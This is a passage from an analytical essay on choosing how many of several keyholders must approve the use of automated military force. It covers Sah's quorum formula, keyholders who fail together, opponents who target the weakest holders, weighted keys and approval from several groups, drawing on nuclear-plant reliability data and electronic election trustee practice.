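The best k is 4 when β = 1, 5 when β = 100 and 6 when β = 10,000. A 4-of-9 lock at β = 10,000 has a cost above 100, which means that the country would be better off with a fleet that nobody could use. Requiring all nine officials to agree would block most legitimate orders, even though each official is 90% reliable.

At β = 100, choosing 4 instead of 5 multiplies the expected loss by 15, while choosing 6 only doubles it. So someone who thinks β is around 100 but isn't sure should prefer 6 to 4. The model also omits the risk that two rival groups of four each open the lock. Even at β = 1, where 4 gives the lowest expected loss in the model, choosing 5 raises it by only about 30%, a small increase to accept for ruling out that risk.

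### Deriving Sah's formula

Raising k by one changes the outcome only when exactly k keys approve, because the old lock would open and the new one would not. For a legitimate order this is a loss, and for an illegitimate order it is a gain. Raising k therefore pays as long as

β × C(n, k) × q2^k × (1 − q2)^(n − k) > C(n, k) × (1 − q1)^k × q1^(n − k).

In the example with β = 100, raising k from 4 to 5 blocks an extra 0.083% of legitimate orders and stops an extra 0.061% of illegitimate ones. Since β weights each illegitimate order 100 times as heavily, the gain is 6.1 and the loss is 0.083. Raising k from 5 to 6 blocks another 0.74% of legitimate orders and stops another 0.0032% of illegitimate ones, for a gain of 0.32 and a loss of 0.74. The loss is larger than the gain, so k should stay at 5.

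The number of groups, C(n, k), appears on both sides and cancels. Following Sah, write t = (1 − q1)/q2 and r = q1/(1 − q2). The condition becomes

β > t^k × r^(n − k).

Taking logarithms gives ln β > n ln r + k ln(t/r), and solving for k gives

k < K, where K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r).

Raising k by one helps as long as k is below K, so the best k is K rounded up to a whole number. If K is already whole, k = K and k = K + 1 are equally good. The best k is 0 if K is below 0, and n if K is above n.

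With the example's values, t = 0.90/0.05 = 18 and r = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, so t/r = 171. At β = 100, K = (4.61 + 20.26)/5.14 = 4.84, which rounds up to 5. K is 3.94 at β = 1 and 5.73 at β = 10,000.

The factor of 171 is also why k changes so slowly with β. Approval is 18 times as likely for a legitimate order as for an illegitimate one, and silence is 9.5 times as likely for an illegitimate order as for a legitimate one. When one keyholder switches from silence to approval, the odds that the order is legitimate therefore rise by a factor of 18 × 9.5 = 171. Requiring one more key makes sense only if β is about 171 times as high. In the example, the best k is 5 for any β from about 1.4 to 232, and 6 from 232 to about 39,700. Unanimity is best only when β exceeds 1.16 billion.

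The formula applies only when 1 − q1 is greater than q2, meaning a keyholder is more likely to approve a legitimate order than an illegitimate one. If the two are equal, an approval carries no information. Sah shows that the best choice is then k = 0, a lock that is always open, when β is below 1, and k = n when β is above 1. If keyholders are more likely to approve illegitimate orders, again only 0 or n can be best, but neither is any good, and the country needs different keyholders. Suppose a ruler has packed the list with loyalists, so that q1 = 0.40 and q2 = 0.70. Even a 9-of-9 lock then passes 4% of illegitimate orders and only 1% of legitimate ones.

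### Better keys do not always call for a higher k

People who store bitcoin behind several keys face the same tradeoff between theft and locking themselves out, and they commonly require 2 of 3 or 3 of 5 keys. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) concludes that improving either security or ease of access allows a higher threshold. In Sah's model, this holds for access but not for security in the nine-keyholder example. Improving access by cutting q1 from 0.10 to 0.02 raises the best k from 5 to 6, but improving security by cutting q2 from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers it from 5 to 4, because fewer keys now give enough protection.

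The disagreement comes from how each model represents security. Ray and Saraswathi define it by how steeply the attacker's chances fall as the threshold rises, so more security makes each extra key more valuable. They also treat all locks with the same fraction k/n as equivalent, which would make 2 of 3 as good as 4 of 6. With the values from the nine-keyholder example, 2 of 3 passes 0.73% of illegitimate orders and 4 of 6 passes 0.0086%. Sah's formula is the better guide when a designer knows the number of keyholders.

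### What more keyholders buy

Adding keyholders can reduce both risks at once, provided k rises too. The next table uses the same values of q1, q2 and β (100), and the best k for each n.

| n | Best k | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 1 in 8,000 | 28 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 1 in 33,000 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.089% | 1 in 30,000 | 0.42 |
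| 15 | 8 | 0.0034% | 1 in 5.5 million | 0.0052 |

On average, 90% of keyholders approve a legitimate order and 5% approve an illegitimate one. With only three keyholders, a few unlikely votes can make either kind of order look like the other. With many keyholders, the share that approves is almost always close to its average, so any quorum well above 5% and well below 90% separates the two. In this example, each extra keyholder raises K by about 0.44, so k grows more slowly than n.

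A designer can therefore always reduce the expected loss further by adding keyholders and adjusting k, so the model has no best n. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems* (1991) proves in general that no pair of k and n is best. With k fixed, however, a best n can exist, because each new keyholder makes capture easier as well as blocking harder. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) finds the n that makes such a system most reliable. In the nine-keyholder example with k fixed at 5, the best n is 9, because a tenth keyholder would add more expected loss from capture than it would remove from blocking.

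In practice, expense and effort limit the number of keyholders. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if evaluating a project cost nothing, a committee could easily avoid errors by continuing to add members. A keyholder for weapons needs secure equipment, protection, training and enough time to judge orders. *Appointed learning for the common good* studies committees whose members must make an effort to inform themselves. When members can learn the right answer fully, the best majority-rule committee is small but always has more than one member. A fifteenth keyholder adds very little if they assume that the other fourteen have read the order.

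The supply of good keyholders is also limited. Suppose a government can find nine officials with the example's values, but the members of a group of fifteen would be, on average, twice as likely to fail in each way (q1 = 0.20, q2 = 0.10). The best k for the fifteen is again 8, but the total cost is 0.76, nearly double the 0.42 for the nine good keyholders.

Bribery is another reason for a large n. In Sah's model, q2 is a fixed chance, but a real plotter looks for the keyholders who are cheapest to bribe. *A Capture Theory of Committees* analyses someone who wants a project approved and can bribe the experts who judge it. The best response is to add members, each with a decisive vote, until bribing them all costs too much, even if the extra members know nothing new. The more corruptible the experts are, the larger the committee should be. Keeping the membership secret has a similar effect,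 since the briber doesn't know whom to approach. For weapons, giving every member a decisive vote is dangerous because k then equals n, and one missing official blocks any use of force. Secrecy avoids that problem but makes it harder for the public to check who holds the keys.

### Estimating q1 from drills and key checks

A government can estimate q1 by sending practice orders and counting how many keyholders approve in time, but this takes many drills. A keyholder who fails one time in ten still has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 drills in a row, so ruling out a q1 of 0.10 or more at the usual 95% standard takes 29 drills without a failure. At four drills a year, that is more than seven years for one keyholder. Pooling the results of all nine would give 36 trials a year, but this only helps if they have similar failure rates.

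Research on nuclear power plants shows that a few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) compares expert predictions with the behaviour of real crews in simulated accidents, fourteen crews in one study and four in another. HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how often people will fail at a task. In tasks where no crew failed, the data excluded only failure probabilities above roughly 0.1, leaving a plausible range of about three orders of magnitude.

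Expert judgement did not fill the gap. In the larger study, analysts' estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, even after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest. Analysts also tended to underestimate failure rates on the hardest tasks, which are closest to the conditions under which a quorum lock would matter most.

Another weakness of drills is that keyholders who know an order is only practice have no reason to refuse it. A drill can show that an official answers the telephone at 3 a.m. but not that he or she would approve an attack. War also raises q1 by killing keyholders and cutting their communications, and a shorter deadline raises it too.

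Even inspections to confirm that the keys exist can fail. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes one such failure in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* An official was supposed to check the president's nuclear authorisation codes at the White House every thirty days. Around 2000, an aide told the official that President Clinton had the codes but was in a meeting. The official agreed to check the next month, when a different checker heard the same story. The Pentagon learned that the codes had been missing for months only when the whole set was due to be replaced. Shelton says that the United States could not have launched its nuclear weapons without them. The Pentagon issued replacements within minutes and changed the rule so that checkers now have to wait until they see the codes.

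During those months, q1 for this one essential key was close to 1, yet nobody had reported a failed inspection. CBS News' *Oops! Did Pres. Clinton Misplace Nuclear Codes?* notes that a retired Air Force officer, Robert Patterson, had described lost codes in an earlier memoir. Shelton thinks Patterson's incident may have been the same one. Patterson blames Clinton and Shelton blames an aide, but either way a checker who accepts someone's word learns nothing about the key.

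### Estimating q2 and β

A government can send keyholders forged orders to see who is fooled, and it can hire people to try to steal keys. These tests give a lower bound on q2, but no drill can measure loyalty, because a keyholder who would join a real coup has good reason to behave well in a test.

Keyholders also differ in reliability. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, study how best to combine passwords, devices and other credentials, given an estimate of each one's chance of loss or leak. They find that adding a few easily lost credentials to a cryptocurrency wallet can cut its failure probability by orders of magnitude, if the rule for combining them takes their weaknesses into account. A plain k-of-n rule does not. Suppose a judge and a general each approve 90% of legitimate orders, but the judge would approve 1% of illegitimate ones and the general 30%. The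 judge's approval is then 90 times as likely for a legitimate order as for an illegitimate one, while the general's is only 3 times as likely. A lock that counts their approvals equally ignores this difference. Giving the judge two shares would take some account of it, but would also make the judge a better target.

Some data exist for the frequency part of β, at least for coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Assuming an average of roughly 150 countries over the period, there has been about one successful or failed attempt for every 14 years of a country's existence. That average is not a reliable estimate for any one country, because coups cluster in some countries and are very rare in others.

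The count also depends on the definition. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list, count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the executive. Their list excludes plots that end before anyone acts and leaders' misuse of force to stay in office, both of which matter for a quorum lock. A good lock would also deter some plotters, so the past rate may not predict the rate after a government installs one.

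The part of β that compares harms is a value judgement. How many blocked orders are as bad as the end of a democracy cannot be determined from data, and two well-informed people could give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Errors in estimating q1 and q2 affect the best k less than they affect the predicted failure rates. If q1 is really 0.30 rather than 0.10, the 5-of-9 lock blocks 9.9% of legitimate orders, 111 times as many as predicted, but the best k falls only to 4. If q2 is really 0.10 rather than 0.05, capture becomes 27 times as likely, but the best k rises only to 6. A designer with rough estimates can therefore use the formula to choose k to within one or two, but not to promise parliament that the lock will fail only once in 30,000 attempts.

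### One formula, two fears

Two defence ministers can both accept Sah's derivation and still want very different quorum sizes. Suppose one fears invasion. She expects missiles to kill officials and cut their telephones, so she sets q1 at 0.30 and keeps q2 at 0.05. She thinks a blocked defence would be as disastrous as a coup and that the two dangers are equally likely, so β = 1. The formula gives her k = 3.

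Her colleague fears a coup. He thinks the keyholders will be easy to reach (q1 = 0.10) but expects the president to appoint friends, so he sets q2 at 0.20. He sets β at 10,000 because he sees little risk of invasion and thinks a successful coup might be permanent. With these values, the formula gives k = 8.

Each would consider the other reckless. On his figures, her 3-of-9 lock passes 26% of illegitimate orders, and on hers, his 8-of-9 lock blocks 80% of legitimate ones. But they can now see what they disagree about, and some of these disagreements can be tested. An exercise that cuts the telephones would test her q1, and examining how the president appoints people would test his q2. They would probably still disagree over β.

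Governments make a similar choice with human armies. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) argues that regimes that seriously fear coups avoid the practices that would make their armies most capable, because the skills that win wars also help officers overthrow a government. It proposes judging the danger of a coup in advance from the strength of a country's political institutions and the history of relations between its civilian leaders and its soldiers. A designer could use the same two crude indicators to estimate q2 and β without having to guess what particular officials are thinking.

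The two fears may also be linked. *The Guardianship Dilemma* argues that a strong foreign threat can make soldiers more loyal, because anyone who overthrows the government must then face the enemy. If keyholders reason the same way, the approach of war raises q1 but lowers q2, and both changes favour a smaller k. The loyalty effect may be weaker with automated force, because plotters who captured a drone fleet intact would be better placed to fight the invader than plotters who had just split their own army.

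### Buchanan and Tullock on choosing a majority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked a broader version of this question in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They consider a citizen who must choose how many members of a group have to agree before the group can act. "External costs", the harm that other people's decisions may do to the citizen, fall as more people must agree. They are zero under unanimity, because the citizen can veto anything harmful. But the time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the number required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

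External costs correspond to capture here, and decision costs correspond to blocking, especially since Buchanan and Tullock include in decision costs the value of agreements that the group never reaches. Considering only one kind of cost gives absurd answers. If only decision costs matter, dictatorship is the most efficient rule, as they remark in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

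Buchanan and Tullock's account includes bargaining, which Sah's formula leaves out. When a group needs only some of its members, it can ignore one who asks for too much and turn to somebody else. Under unanimity, the group needs everyone's consent, so each member can demand something in return, and Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement in a large group to become almost impossible. For a quorum lock, this means that q1 rises as k approaches n, because keyholders discover that they can hold out for favours. In the example, a 9-of-9 lock blocks 61% of legitimate orders even if no keyholder does this.

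Sah and Stiglitz reach a more reassuring result by assuming that all members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. Suppose each member approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time, and at least one of these rates is not exactly half. Each member then does best by voting on their own information, whatever k is, so changing the quorum would not change q1 or q2. That may hold for nine duty officers who share a mission, but nine politicians from rival parties will behave more like Buchanan and Tullock's bargainers.

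The two pairs of economists also differ on majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about it and consider 51% hardly better than 49%. Sah and Stiglitz find that a majority is best in one case, when members are equally prone to both errors and β = 1. Neither account includes the danger of two rival groups opening the same lock. For weapons, that danger makes the step from just under half to just over half more important than any other.

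Buchanan and Tullock also conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions. They expect citizens to insist on near-unanimity where collective action could take away basic rights, even though decisions will be slow. Decisions about ordinary public services can be made by a smaller majority. The same reasoning supports a higher k for using drones inside the country than for renewing a patrol along the border.

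Buchanan and Tullock are hopeful that people can agree on such rules, because someone choosing a constitution doesn't know whether they will win or lose later decisions. A party that might lose the next election has reason to want a lock that the government cannot open alone, but that still works if the party wins. They admit that this breaks down when a society has a permanent dominant group, because its members already know they will be on the winning side.

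## Allowing for keyholders who fail together

By the arithmetic of the last section, a 9-of-9 lock passes one illegitimate order in 512 billion. That figure is 0.05 to the ninth power, which is correct only if the keyholders fail independently. Suppose instead that one contractor makes all nine signing devices, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that the plotters control the contractor. Controlling the contractor would give them all nine keys, so the lock would pass at least one illegitimate order in 1,000, about half a billion times the original estimate.

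A common cause is a single event that makes several keyholders fail together. If it affects all nine holders, it sets a minimum failure rate that no choice of k can lower. It adds the same amount to the expected loss at every k, so it makes the lock worse without changing the best quorum. A common cause that affects only some of the holders changes the best quorum, sometimes by a lot.

Independence is the most dangerous assumption in Sah's model, partly because wrongly assuming it causes such large errors. Doubling q2 makes capture 27 times as likely in a 5-of-9 lock, but putting four of the nine keys in one organisation makes it 340 times as likely. The error is also hard to notice, because each holder can have an ordinary record in drills. The problem appears only when someone checks whether holders fail on the same days.

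### What keyholders can share

| What the keyholders share | How it can cause blocking | How it can cause capture |
|---|---|---|
| A building or a meeting | One missile kills them | One armed group holds them all at gunpoint |
| A communications network | One outage cuts them off | One intruder sends them all the same forged order |
| A superior | One instruction to refuse | One instruction to approve |
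| A political party | The party decides to oppose the order | The party decides to back a coup |
| A device supplier | One faulty update disables the devices | One hidden flaw gives away the keys |
| A source of information | One false report that all is well | One false report of an attack |

Military planners worry most about the first two kinds of blocking. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on locks for this setting. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, he calls a strike on the leadership a decapitation attack. After such an attack, the officers at a missile battery may all be alive and willing, but they are blocked if they depended on one headquarters for the codes.

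False information can mislead several commands at once. On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway", according to the National Security Archive. The same display appeared simultaneously at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Nine keyholders watching those screens would all have based their judgement on the same false warning.

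Sources disagree about what caused the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It says that test software had somehow moved into the live warning display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. In both accounts, a single fault put false data on many screens. It helped that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which did not depend on NORAD's computer and had detected no missiles.

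When false warnings returned in June 1980, command posts showed different things at different times, and no sensor had detected anything, according to a declassified talking paper (the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*). The disagreement gave officers a reason to doubt the warnings. Keyholders for automated force should likewise get their information from separate sources, or at least be able to check the raw sensor data themselves.

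Making the keys can also introduce a common cause of failure. Ingemarsson and Simmons pointed out that every earlier secret-sharing scheme relied on a single trusted party, a person or a device, to choose the secret and hand out the shares. Anyone who corrupts that party has the whole secret before any keyholder receives a share.

Engineers at nuclear power plants have measured common-cause failures for decades, because plants rely on spare pumps and generators that are useless if they all fail together. Their basic statistic is the alpha factor, the share of failure events in which one cause disables a given number of components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an overall value of 1.07% for the failure of two motor-driven pumps. The value is 3.47% among failures with environmental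 causes, such as heat, smoke or debris.

Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together about once in a million demands. But two pumps have about two failure events per 1,000 demands, and if only 1% of those events disable both pumps, both fail about once in 50,000 demands, or about twenty times as often.

The plant data are also somewhat encouraging. Recorded common-cause failures at American plants fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues note that the scarcity of recent events now makes the statistics harder to estimate. Estimation is much harder still for keyholders, because no country has a database of officials who were corrupted together. Keyholders can also fail together because they belong to the same political party, a risk that has no equivalent among pumps.

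### Four keys in one organisation

In this version of the nine-keyholder example, q1 = 0.10, q2 = 0.05 and β = 100 as before, but one body holds four of the keys. (One firm held four of the nine keys to the Ronin bridge, a cryptocurrency system from which hackers stole a large sum.) The body's four keys fail together, so with probability 0.10 none of them approves a legitimate order in time, and with probability 0.05 all of them approve an illegitimate one. The other five holders remain independent, and each key on its own is as reliable as before.

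With k = 5, there are two ways for an illegitimate order to pass:

- The plotters capture the body, which has probability 0.05, and then need only one of the other five holders. The chance that all five hold out is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of getting at least one is 22.6%. Multiplying, 0.05 × 0.226 = 1.13%.
- The plotters fail to capture the body and need all five of the others. The chance is 0.95 × 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%, which is too small to matter.

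Capture therefore rises from 0.0033% to about 1.1%.

The chance of blocking is calculated the same way. If the body fails, which has probability 0.10, all five of the other holders must approve. The probability that they do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the order is blocked 41% of the time. This case adds 0.10 × 0.41 = 4.1% to the overall chance of blocking. If the body approves, only one more approval is needed, and the chance that all five others fail is one in 100,000. The overall chance of blocking therefore rises from 0.089% to about 4.1%.

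The next table shows the total cost for each k, calculated with the same steps. As before, a lock that never opens scores 100.

| k of 9 | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Total cost | Total cost if all nine were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81% | 1 in 20 | 501 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 1 in 88 | 117 | **0.42** |
| 6 | 10.0% | 1 in 885 | 21.3 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 10.8% | 1 in 17,000 | **11.3** | 5.3 |
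| 8 | 17.3% | 1 in 670,000 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 46.9% | 1 in 64 million | 46.9 | 61.3 |

Allowing for keyholders who fail together raises the best k from 5 to 7. Going from 5 to 6 blocks another 5.9% of legitimate orders, but it stops another 1.02% of illegitimate ones, which count 100 times as much. With that weighting, going from 6 to 7 loses 0.7 points by blocking legitimate orders and gains 10.7 by stopping illegitimate ones. Going from 7 to 8 loses 6.6 points and gains 0.6.

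A government that wrongly assumed its keyholders would fail independently and chose a 5-of-9 quorum would have a total cost of 117, which is higher than that of a fleet nobody could use. The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If the government chose a 7-of-9 quorum because it feared a cluster that did not exist, its total cost would be 5.3 instead of 0.42.

Even at the best k, the clustered lock's expected loss is 27 times that of the independent one. At 6 of 9 or above, the five outside holders can't open the lock without the body, so the body has a veto and blocking jumps to 10% and can't go lower. With this cluster, a 7-of-9 rule in effect requires the body plus three of the other five holders.

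Taking keys away from the body is far better. If it keeps one key and the other three are destroyed without replacement, six independent holders remain. The best quorum is then 4 of 6, with an expected loss of 2.4, almost four-fifths lower than with all nine keys.

Shared failure matters even if the body doesn't fail as a unit every time. If the chance of getting all four keys at once is 1% instead of 5%, that route alone still gives plotters a 0.01 × 0.226 = 0.23% chance of opening a 5-of-9 lock, about 70 times the independent estimate.

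Sah's formula can't be used for a lock like this because its derivation assumes that every group of k holders is equally likely to approve. Here, groups that include the body have a different chance of approving from groups that don't. The shortcut of raising k until the total cost stops falling can also fail. At β = 1, for example, the total cost is 5.2 at k = 3, rises to 5.8 at k = 4 and falls back to 5.2 at k = 5, so the designer has to work out every row.

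### An opponent who picks targets

So far each failure has been a matter of chance. To allow for plotters who target the keyholders easiest to make fail, we can give each keyholder a difficulty score that combines the money, effort and risk it takes to make that holder fail. The difficulty of capturing the lock is the sum of the k lowest scores, and the difficulty of blocking it is the sum of the n − k + 1 lowest.

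Suppose the nine prices are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9.

| k of 9 | Cost of capture | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 10 |
| 7 | 28 | 6 |
| 8 | 36 | 3 |
| 9 | 45 | 1 |

At k = 5, capture and blocking each require the five cheapest holders, for a total price of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. At k = 8, capture requires the eight cheapest, for 36, but blocking requires only the two cheapest, for 3. A government that chose k = 8 because it feared a coup would let a foreign enemy ground the whole fleet for a twelfth of the price of capturing it.

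With this method, the designer compares prices with what each opponent can spend. If domestic plotters could spend 20 and the foreign enemy 8, k = 6 stops both. If the enemy could spend 12, no k works, because stopping the plotters takes k = 6 or more and stopping the enemy takes k = 5 or less. The government then has to add holders or protect them better.

Protection should go to the holders with the lowest prices. At k = 5, raising the weakest holder's price from 1 to 6 lifts both totals from 15 to 20, while raising the strongest holder's price from 9 to 90 changes neither. Heavy protection for one official may therefore keep that person safe without making the lock more secure.

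Clusters are also cheap to buy. Suppose the four most expensive holders, priced 6 to 9, are on paper the best keyholders in the country, but all come under one director who can order them to approve or refuse. If the director's price is 9, the plotters can buy the director and the cheapest outsider for a total of 10, instead of 15.

Giving each keyholder a single price is a simplification, because blocking someone is often easier than capturing them. A judge who would never take a bribe can still be locked in a lift for an hour. Plotters also need secrecy, and each extra person they approach may report them, whereas an enemy who jams telephones doesn't mind being noticed. Designers should therefore estimate separate prices for capturing and blocking each holder. The price of capturing several holders may also rise faster than the sum of their individual prices.

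### How independent trustees are in practice

Elections provide the best evidence on whether real keyholders act independently. Many electronic voting systems encrypt the ballots and split the decryption key among trustees, so no single official can read how people voted. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira reviewed how this works in practice. They found that trustees rarely understand their responsibilities, typically all run the same software, and often just push the buttons they are told to push.

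In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens using devices and software that somebody else had supplied. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives that held copies of the keys. Anyone with access to the safes could therefore get all the keys, whatever quorum k the software required. The stakes were small, since voters cast 113 ballots.

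UCLouvain, a Belgian university, took more care. It chose trustees from different groups of voters and gave them laptops without hard disks or network connections, and the organisers destroyed the start-up discs afterwards. The trustees kept their own keys, but they still depended on outside experts to supervise the process. They also depended on software that apparently came from a single source, although it was short enough to review on the spot.

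Swiss Post went further with equipment. It holds four keys on four components, each running a different operating system, so a flaw in one system does not expose the rest. Several expert teams operate the components, but all seem to answer to Swiss Post. The Swiss cantons hold other keys, which may add more independence than the different operating systems do. In Estonia, at least in an early version of its system, a single device held the whole key, although several officials had to insert their tokens before it would decrypt the ballots.

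Benaloh and colleagues also note that an organiser is tempted to undo the split by keeping copies of every key, because if a trustee loses a key and the count fails, the public is likely to blame the organiser more than the volunteer. The fear of a lost key is reasonable. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that in 2025 a professional association of cryptographers had to void its own election after one of three required trustees lost a key. A defence ministry would feel the same temptation more strongly, because a lost key could leave the country undefended.

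These are only four cases, with patchy documentation, and keyholders for weapons would get more training than volunteers in Idaho. But armed forces like standard equipment from one approved contractor, so shared devices may be a bigger problem for them than for elections. It would be unwise to assume that keyholders fail independently unless someone has checked.

As a remedy, Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human trustees with secure chips, preferably from several manufacturers, which would sign a record of everything they decrypt. Auditors could then check afterwards whether anyone had asked the chips to decrypt too much. This suits ballots better than weapons, because the chips would decrypt whatever the administrator submitted, and the record would reveal an illegal attack only after it had happened.

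### Choosing the holders

Keyholders should differ in whatever could make them fail together: their institutions, appointers, locations and equipment. A shared appointer is the easiest of these to overlook. Even if nine keyholders come from nine ministries, a president who appointed them all and can dismiss them all may be able to control all nine keys.

Distance alone does little to prevent keyholders from failing together. In *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, Smith (2019) distinguishes decentralised control from physical distribution. The internet's domain name system runs on machines all over the world, but one organisation administers it. Similarly, spreading keyholders across nine bunkers protects against a missile, but not against a general who commands all nine.

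Rivals make good keyholders for preventing capture. *Electt* (2020), a design for an election system, gives keys to the candidates and to observers, so a party needs more than half of those keys, possibly including its opponents', to rig the vote. But only the operators have access to a second set of keys, for the servers. With weapons, though, an opposition leader who holds a key may refuse a legitimate order just to embarrass the government.

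Personal ties between keyholders also matter, because one may disclose a share to another. Candel, Géraud-Stewart and Naccache (2019), in *How to compartment secrets*, assign a probability to each such disclosure and ask which people should receive shares to minimise the chance that one of them ends up with enough to rebuild the secret. Two discreet officials married to each other may be a worse choice than two slightly careless strangers, because spouses may be more likely to confide in each other.

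A common rule of thumb is that no single body should hold enough keys to open the lock or to block it. For 5 of 9, that would allow four keys each, which the earlier calculation shows is far too many. With one body holding several keys that fail together and everyone else independent, a 5-of-9 lock passes illegitimate orders at these rates:

| Keys held by the body | Illegitimate orders passed |
|---|---|
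| 1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 610 |
| 4 | 1 in 88 |
| 5 | 1 in 20 |

The same limit should apply to suppliers, buildings and parties. If three manufacturers each supply three devices, one corrupt manufacturer can't open the lock alone, but plotters working with it need only two more keys.

The keyholders can also avoid relying on one trusted party by generating the key jointly, each contributing a random part. But Benaloh and colleagues show how a well-known method for doing this fails when most of the participants are dishonest. In a 3-of-3 lock, one cheat waits until the other two have published their contributions, then chooses one that cancels theirs and leaves a key the cheat already knows. If one of the other two is an accomplice, the third sees nothing wrong. The keyholders can prevent this by each committing to a contribution before seeing the others, or by each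 proving that they know the secret behind their own.

### Weighted keys

The method that gave the factor of 171 in the last section also gives the extra weight a more reliable holder should have. The judge approves 90% of legitimate orders and 1% of illegitimate ones, while the general approves 90% and 30%. When the judge switches from silence to approval, the odds that the order is legitimate rise by a factor of 90 × 9.9 = 891. For the general, the factor is 3 × 7 = 21. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors, which multiply, into weights that can be added. The judge's weight is 6.8 and the general's is 3.0, so the judge should count a little more than twice as much.

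Shamir gave senior people more weight by issuing them extra shares. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, objects that the most important holders then have the most secret data to guard, and proposes geometric schemes in which everyone holds the same amount but some pieces are more powerful. Simmons also insists that ranks must be able to combine. If two colonels or three majors can launch a missile, then one colonel and two majors should be able to as well. A points system allows this. If each colonel counts for 3 points, each major counts for 2, and a launch requires 6, the mixed group succeeds with 7 points, while one colonel and one major fail with 5.

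However, giving one keyholder extra weight deliberately creates a common cause of failure. In a lock that needs 5 of 9, a holder with weight 4 is arithmetically the same as the body with four keys, so the chance of capture is also 1.1%. Large weights make sense only for a holder who is much more reliable than the others.

### Requiring approval from several groups

Another way to deal with a cluster is to require approval from outside it. Simmons gives the example of a treaty that requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to agree before a controlled action can be taken. Four Russians could act alone under an ordinary 4-of-8 rule, but under the treaty no number of Russians can act without two Americans.

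Some classes of American weapons have used a simple version. According to Simmons, their enabling code had four symbols, and each of two teams knew only two of them. The split was imperfect because each team already knew half the code. If the symbols were digits, an outsider would have 10,000 possible codes to try, but either team would have only 100.

Each required group also gains a veto. In the treaty example, either country can stop the action by keeping its team at home, and an enemy can stop it by destroying either team. Simmons describes an alternative in which the United Nations provides a third team and the action needs two members from each of at least two teams. No team then has a veto, but any two teams can overrule the third.

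We compare these rules by dividing the nine keyholders into three groups of three, perhaps from the executive, the legislature and the courts. The values of q1 and q2 are the same as before. The first two columns give results when all nine keyholders are independent, and the last two give results when one whole group has already failed.

| Rule | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Blocked if one group is lost | Passed if one group is captured |
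|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 1 in 30,000 | 11% | 1 in 31 |
| Any 6 of 9 | 0.83% | 1 in 870,000 | 47% | 1 in 450 |
| 2 of 3 in at least two groups | 0.23% | 1 in 6,400 | 5.5% | 1 in 69 |
| 2 of 3 in every group | 8.2% | 1 in 2.6 million | 100% | 1 in 19,000 |

Requiring approval from every group gives by far the best protection when plotters control one of them, but it is the only one of these rules that fails completely when a single missile wipes out a group. Requiring two of three groups does worse than requiring 5 of 9 keyholders when all the keyholders are independent, but better when a whole group is captured or lost. That trade should appeal to a designer who doubts that the keyholders are independent.

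Grouping also reduces the protection against an opponent who chooses individuals. Under the every-group rule, capture takes six people, but blocking takes only two from the same group. The total is eight, compared with ten for a plain quorum among nine keyholders. With n keyholders, no rule can give a total above n + 1. If blocking takes at least b people, any b − 1 can be absent without blocking the order, so the remaining n − b + 1 must be enough to open the lock.

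A required group is less fragile if its members can stand in for one another. Some election organisers pair their trustees and give both members of a pair the same key, so either can act. Benaloh and colleagues describe a version for three trustees around a table, where each gives a copy of their key to the person on the left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so no single trustee has a veto, but a plot also needs only two people instead of three.

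The every-group rule fits acts that can wait, such as loading a new AI model or changing the list of keyholders, because a government has time to replace a missing group or argue with one that refuses. It is a poor choice for defence against an invasion, since the invader could block the defence by destroying one group.

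## Getting enough approvals in time

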